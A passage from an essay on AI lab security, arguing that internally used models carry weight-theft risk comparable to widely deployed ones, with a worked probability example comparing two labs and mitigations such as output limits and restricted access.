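A lab that serves no customers may hold the most valuable weights, so having few deployments doesn't necessarily make a lab safe. A model's lead is greatest before its release, but estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up start only when the public gets access. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open-weight models take another four to catch up, a thief who steals it on the first day of internal use gets a seven-month lead, rather than the four months from stealing it at release.

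An internal model has few outside hosts, but it may have some, because many labs train on rented machines. Many researchers may work with it, and some of their work requires much closer access to the weights than a customer ever gets.

Suppose two labs have one model each. The first serves its model from twenty data centres, and twenty of its staff can reach the weights. The second keeps its model at two sites and serves no customers, but 200 researchers can reach the weights. Using the earlier figures of 1% a year for each site and 0.1% for each person with access, the yearly chance of a theft is 19.8% at both labs. If the second lab's model would do twice as much harm in the wrong hands, its expected harm is twice as high, but measuring risk by the number of deployments would put that harm at zero.

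The second lab has better options for lowering its risk. Because no customers are waiting for answers, it can put tight output limits on its servers, as RAND suggests for research machines, or move the most sensitive work to an isolated network. Cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 20 would lower its risk to 3.9%. The first lab would still face an 18.2% risk from its data centres even if nobody on its staff could reach the weights.

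A sample safety framework from METR (2025) includes measures such as encrypting unreleased weights and limiting unmonitored internal access to them. Labs can easily neglect these measures because customers and outside testers mostly see released models.
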